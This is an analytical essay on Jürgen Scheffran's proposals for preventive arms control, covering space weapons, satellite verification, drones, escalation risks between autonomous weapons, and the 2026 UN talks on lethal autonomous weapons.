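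When China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had refrained from anti-satellite tests since the mid-1980s. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests with missiles launched from Earth. This was close to what Scheffran had wanted, but by then four countries had shown that they could destroy a satellite.

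He returned to the subject in 2023 with Dieter Engels and Ekkehard Sieker, his co-editors on two books about space weapons in the 1980s. In the title of their talk, which appears in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wissenschaft für den Frieden* (2023), they wrote that it was once again "five to twelve", the German expression for the last minute. They warned, as they had nearly forty years earlier, that countries were close to stationing weapons in space. In 2001 Scheffran had written that the opportunity to prevent a space arms race might never come again. That opportunity has evidently lasted longer than he feared, although the tests since 2007 have reduced it.

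### Whether leading states would accept limits

A country with a technological lead has little reason to give it up. Petermann and colleagues noted that the United States, France and Britain treated military-technological superiority as central to their security policy. Meier (2013) wrote in *Gibt es einen Formwandel der Rüstungskontrolle?* that the American lead was especially large in missile defence and long-range precision weapons.

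Scheffran answers that a lead does not last and can create new weaknesses. The United States depends more on satellites than any other country, so it has the most to lose from weapons that destroy them. He argues that even the United States may want international limits once other countries have long-range missiles, anti-satellite weapons and lasers. This is plausible, but it makes prevention difficult, because the leading country's interest in limits grows as its rivals catch up, and by then the weapons may already be in service.

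The ABM Treaty shows that a leading state may accept limits on a weapon that promises little lasting advantage while keeping one that seems useful. American scientists had warned publicly that missile defences could not protect the country, and Altmann thinks such arguments played a part in the agreements of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union limited defences strictly and strategic missiles moderately, but did not stop missiles with several warheads, in which the United States was ahead.

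Even that judgement can change. In 2025 President Trump, encouraged by Israel's apparent success against Iranian attacks, revived the goal of defending the whole United States against missiles. Altmann cites independent experts who estimate that Israel stopped only 80 to 85 per cent of Iran's missiles, which carried conventional warheads. He considers complete protection of the much larger United States against nuclear missiles no more credible than it was forty or sixty years ago.

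### Software, transparency and new means of verification

Most of the limits Scheffran proposed concern things that others can see or measure, such as a launch, a mirror or a satellite's orbit. An inspector can count drones, however, without learning whether their software allows them to attack on their own, and the owner can change the software after the inspector has left. The German researchers Dickow and Hansel saw a greater need than ever for preventive arms control in robotics and information technology, but found no international regimes for it. Rapid development adds to the problem, with new versions of drone technology now appearing within weeks instead of years, according to PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), published by a Frankfurt peace research institute.

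Negotiators could instead limit the machines, their weapons and their tests, or ban certain uses, as they did with blinding lasers. These measures would not prove that a particular program is absent, so a software ban would require more trust than a missile ban.

Petermann and colleagues argued that preventive arms control generally depends on trust. They warned that its "technological approach" would lack a foundation without transparency and measures to build confidence and security. One of their options was an international register of weapons research at the United Nations. Scheffran's proposals largely meet the condition of trust, since they include launch notifications, hotlines and shared data alongside bans. But the rivals who most need such measures are the least likely to agree on them, because they distrust each other most. In 2026 the PRIF Blog described arms control as "at best,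 in a coma", mainly for political reasons.

Better monitoring can help even when rivals refuse to negotiate, and Scheffran called for it in 2005, with or without an agreement. Only a few treaties with formal verification remain, according to *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), in which the German research network CNTR announced its report on new opportunities for verification "with and without treaties".

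Satellites are the most developed example. In the same 2023 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation as Scheffran's talk, the Bonn researcher Ryan Swan revives an old proposal for an independent agency that would observe military activity from space. More than 120 countries initially supported it, but the superpowers refused to give up their dominance, and without their money the agency was too expensive. Swan reports that the cost of small observation satellites has since fallen from about 400 million dollars to as little as 1 million. Companies in more than 30 countries now operate satellites, some with radar that works through clouds. These changes make it easier to build the international monitoring system that Scheffran proposed in 2005, which would give every party to an agreement the same data.

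AI could help analysts search far more images than they could examine themselves. The Friedensgutachten institutes recommend that Germany hold a workshop on using AI in verification, because new methods must first gain international acceptance. A government accused of cheating will want to know who trained the system and whether anyone can check its findings. If nobody can, the government will dismiss them as its rival's propaganda. An AI system's warning would therefore be most useful as a reason to send inspectors, who can enter a site only if a treaty or the host government allows it.

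## Drones, autonomous weapons and networked war

Scheffran has written far less about drones and robotic weapons than about missiles and space. His main statements about these weapons are short passages in two general essays on technology and conflict, neither of which treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject. The first essay appeared in FIfF-Kommunikation in 2015 and draws on a talk he gave in Berlin and an article on conflicts over technology in Wissenschaft und Frieden. The second appeared in 2016 in Blätter, a German political monthly, and repeats several sentences of the first almost word for word.

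The author note to the 2015 essay lists five scientific organisations Scheffran belongs to, including INES and FONAS. It does not list the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), but this is only weak evidence that he is not a member. Jürgen Altmann is the German physicist who helped to found ICRAC in 2009.

### Networked war

Scheffran uses "networked war" (*vernetzter Krieg*) to mean war whose causes, means and effects run through civilian society and its technical networks. He writes that the Bundeswehr draws on civilian research and coordinates its planning with civil defence and disaster relief.

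Missiles, satellites, drones, robots and cyber tools let states project power across the planet and into nearby space. Advances in micro-, nano- and biotechnology also make it possible to use force in very small spaces. Scheffran's examples are microbes, miniature combat robots and attacks on home computers. War can then reach people's homes and even their bodies. This sounded speculative in 2015, but small drones in Ukraine now chase individual soldiers into trenches and buildings.

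Scheffran also argues that the distinction between soldier and civilian is fading. In Rwanda, Syria and Iraq, armed groups fought within societies, without clear fronts. The attackers of 11 September 2001 used civilian airliners against civilian targets, and afterwards a suitcase left at a railway station could look like an act of war. He writes that refugees reaching Europe become involuntary combatants on a "home front", apparently meaning that governments treat them as a security threat.

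A concept that covers drones, suitcases and refugees describes well how wars draw in civilians, but it gives a diplomat little help in deciding which weapon to limit first. It also risks blurring the distinction between civilians and combatants, which the laws of war use to protect civilians. Scheffran himself writes that people should make the differences between civilian and military tasks clearer.

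In his best-known sentence on drones, which appears in both essays, Scheffran warns that anyone who believes spy software, drones or micro-robots will make the world safer will end up threatened by them. He gives two reasons. First, police forces, intelligence services and armies accept limits on new tools only reluctantly, as the scandal over surveillance by the American NSA showed, so citizens may have to fear their own government. Second, he adds in Blätter, innovations eventually benefit all sides.

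Events soon supported the second reason, when Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in 2016 and 2017. But a country whose enemy already has drones gains no safety by doing without them. Russian drones would strike Ukrainian cities whether or not Ukraine had its own. The warning is therefore a much stronger argument for limits that bind both sides than for one side giving up drones alone.

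### Networked peace

Scheffran proposes networked peace (*vernetzter Frieden*) as an alternative to networked war, by which he means preventing conflict through cooperation, participation and control of technology. He argues that networks give power to critics of war as well as to armies. The peace movement of the early 1980s dominated public debate without the internet, and opponents of the Iraq war used digital networks to organise worldwide protests in 2003. He concedes that the protests did not stop the war and that the Arab Spring, in which social media played a large part, brought no lasting peaceful change. His examples suggest that networks are better at mobilising people than at changing what governments do.

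The programme combines measures against the causes of conflict with control of technology. Scheffran wants preventive arms control and civil clauses to contain the military use of research. Using resources more efficiently would reduce the environmental damage and scarcity that he counts among the causes of war. He also calls for technologies that help people solve problems together, rules for assessing the consequences of technology, and public participation in decisions about it. Those decisions should cover every stage of a technology's life, from basic research through testing and use to disposal.

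Preventive arms control could limit drones and robots most directly, but here Scheffran only names it. He does not say which machines states should ban, whether a ban should cover possession or only use, or how anyone would verify it. He had been much more specific about space weapons, suggesting altitudes, distances and minimum satellite sizes. A reader who wants a proposal for robotic weapons has to work one out from his older texts or turn to other authors.

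### How small faults spread

Scheffran's argument about coupled technical systems is more developed. In Blätter, he starts with nuclear fission. Splitting the first nucleus takes a trigger, but each split can then set off others, and the reaction grows exponentially. A power plant holds this reaction at the threshold where it just sustains itself, which yields the most energy without destroying the plant. A disturbance that temporarily disables the controls can cause a disaster.

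Scheffran thinks people run much of the modern world in a similar way. Companies remove spare time and stock from supply chains, and engineers couple systems as tightly as they can without causing a collapse. The American sociologist Charles Perrow called the failures that still occur "normal accidents", because they follow from the design of the system. Scheffran contrasts these systems with rainforests and coral reefs, which evolved with enough redundancy to withstand ordinary shocks.

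His main example is Fukushima. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people in Japan and cut power to a nuclear plant, where several reactors exploded. The disaster affected stock markets and the oil price. Car and electronics companies around the world reduced production because they lacked Japanese parts, and Germany changed its energy policy.

Only some links in this chain depended on human decisions. The reactors overheated because cooling failed, and nobody on site could simply decide to prevent it. The German government, however, could have decided to keep its nuclear plants running. People can stop a chain where it depends on their decision, but they can also start one. Scheffran's account of Chernobyl, for example, includes a misjudgement by the plant's staff during a failed test.

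Scheffran applies this argument to weapons only in outline. In 2015 he listed arms technology, alongside nuclear and chemical plants, among the large technologies that nobody can fully control. In a 2016 essay that also covers his cascades, he described automated and robotised battlefields and wrote that technical development drives a spiral of violence. Neither essay explains how a fault in a drone or a robot could set off fighting.

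### Machines that react to machines

Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer supplied this missing step in 2017. They imagined two countries in a severe crisis whose autonomous weapons monitor each other at close range. Each side knows it could lose many machines within seconds if it waits, so it programs them to respond at once. Then a sensor misreads a reflection of the sun as a missile launch, or a program malfunctions, and one machine fires. The other side's machines detect a real attack and fire back.

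As an invented example, suppose each response takes half a second and uses twice as many weapons as the last. After one mistaken shot, the tenth response would come five seconds later and use 1,024 weapons. If an operator had to approve each response and took 30 seconds to do so, the same escalation would take about five minutes, and there would be ten chances to stop it.

Testing cannot rule this out, because each army keeps its software secret from its rival and nobody can test the two systems together. Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to the sudden stock-market crashes that trading programs have caused by reacting to each other. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two hostile armies have no common authority that could halt their systems.

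Fukushima is a poor guide to how armies can reduce risk. The owner of a power plant can install backup generators or run the reactor more cautiously, at some cost, but an army that slows its weapons down lets its opponent shoot first. Because neither side can safely add this kind of safety margin alone, the case for an agreement is stronger for autonomous weapons than for most risky technologies.

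The likelihood of this escalation is uncertain. Governments do not want accidental wars, and they may find the loss of a machine easier to accept than the death of a pilot. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and stressed that nobody had been on board. But that restraint depended on a president having time to reconsider, which weapons that return fire automatically would not allow.

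Altmann (2019) complained in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, a statement to a Bundestag committee, that the international debate gave too little attention to military stability and concentrated on whether control programs could comply with the laws of war. The two problems are separate, because a robot that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could still start a war by misreading a radar signal.

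### The case for armed drones

Most of Altmann and Sauer's argument does not apply to armed drones, whose operators can still stop an escalation. In Germany the dispute over such drones reached a critical point in 2013, when the government had just abandoned the Euro Hawk surveillance drone and seemed likely to buy armed ones.

Supporters argued that armed drones protect soldiers because a drone can circle above a patrol for hours and strike an attacker without putting a pilot at risk. They saw drones as another major advance in military technology, like the tank and the aeroplane. They thought the important issue was how politicians decided to use a weapon, and that existing law already limited this sufficiently. Germany eventually agreed to arm its Heron TP drones in 2022.

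Scheffran warns that new weapons reach all sides, which partly rebuts the claim that drones protect soldiers. Drones protected Western soldiers in Afghanistan, where the Taliban had nothing comparable, but in Ukraine they are among the greatest dangers to soldiers on both sides. His warning is still no reason to deny a patrol its drone when the enemy will have drones anyway.

Scheffran's remark that security agencies resist limits is relevant to the claim about existing law, since law protects people only if governments obey it. However, his evidence concerns surveillance, and he does not examine any drone strike or say which rule is missing. His argument about cascades is even weaker here, because an operator can refuse to fire. He also does not compare drones with the aircraft and artillery that an army would otherwise use. Neither essay answers the supporters' strongest point, that a drone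 can do a dangerous job without a crew.

Some peace researchers now accept armed drones for defence. In *Abschreckung vs. Rüstungskontrolle?* (Wissenschaft & Frieden, 2026), Max Mutschler wants NATO to deter Russia by making an attack on the Baltic states look unlikely to succeed. He recommends acquiring more short- and medium-range armed drones, as well as defences against them. He would combine this with limits on long-range weapons, which can hit critical infrastructure far behind the front and leave governments little time to decide in a crisis. The article appeared in an issue on new technologies in war, and Scheffran helps to edit the journal.

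Range is a more practical criterion than autonomy because others can observe it, but it does not neatly separate defence from attack. A short-range drone can support invading troops as well as defending ones, and engineers can often extend a drone's range with a larger battery or fuel tank.

### The UN talks in 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group finished its latest round of work in early September 2026 with a non-binding text. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the last night, and that the United States particularly wanted latitude on how humans exercise judgement. The campaign Stop Killer Robots complained that negotiators had weakened the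 definition of an autonomous weapon and the measures to protect civilians.

Supporters of a treaty then placed their hopes in the convention's review conference in November. Midway through, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the conference's last two days.

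| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a protocol, or only "consider and formulate" an instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
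| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final wording leaves open what the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Løvold blames the United States as well. His account supports this for the earlier drafts, which both countries weakened, but the objections he describes from the final hours came from Russia. He clearly wants a treaty and considers the result a failure. A more hopeful reading is that the states may still turn the instrument into a binding protocol, though any one of them can prevent it.

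Even the stronger drafts would have done little about the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe. These drafts concentrated on clarifying international humanitarian law, with new rules only "where necessary". The debate centres on human control, but Marxsen (2026) finds in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states have yet to define it precisely. He urges Germany to work hard for international rules, since the Bundeswehr itself plans to use weapons with autonomous functions.

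Løvold concludes that states which want such rules must now pursue them elsewhere. In 1997, after the CCW failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated one outside it. Neither Russia nor the United States joined, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise the weapons and bind many armies, but it could not prevent an escalation between powers that had not joined.

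### Ukraine and the hope of acting early

It is too late to set limits on armed drones before they are deployed. *Automatisierter Krieg* (Blätter, 2026) describes how uncrewed and increasingly automated systems have become central to the war in Ukraine, and armies now leave part of target selection to technology. After the Geneva conference, humanitarian groups warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy (Foulkes, *Killer robots*, 2026).

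The position is less clear for autonomous weapons, because a drone can become one in small steps. Some drones in Ukraine use software to steer the last stretch to a target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. If the software can also search an area and choose a vehicle to attack, the drone has become an autonomous weapon, even though it may look no different. An army at war has a strong reason to take this step, since a drone that needs no radio link is much harder to jam.

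The war in Ukraine also shows a weakness in the test bans that Scheffran relied on for missiles and space weapons. Engineers there change a drone's software, send it to the front and learn from the result. Testing and use are often the same event, so a test ban would have little separate testing to prohibit.

Even after autonomous weapons exist, states could require an operator to choose each target, a rule on use like the one for blinding lasers. In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a way to check compliance with such a rule. Armies would keep tamper-proof records of every attack, which inspectors could later examine to see whether a person had made the decision. Inspectors would not need to examine the software in advance, but a government would have to hand over records of its own attacks, perhaps while the war was still going on.
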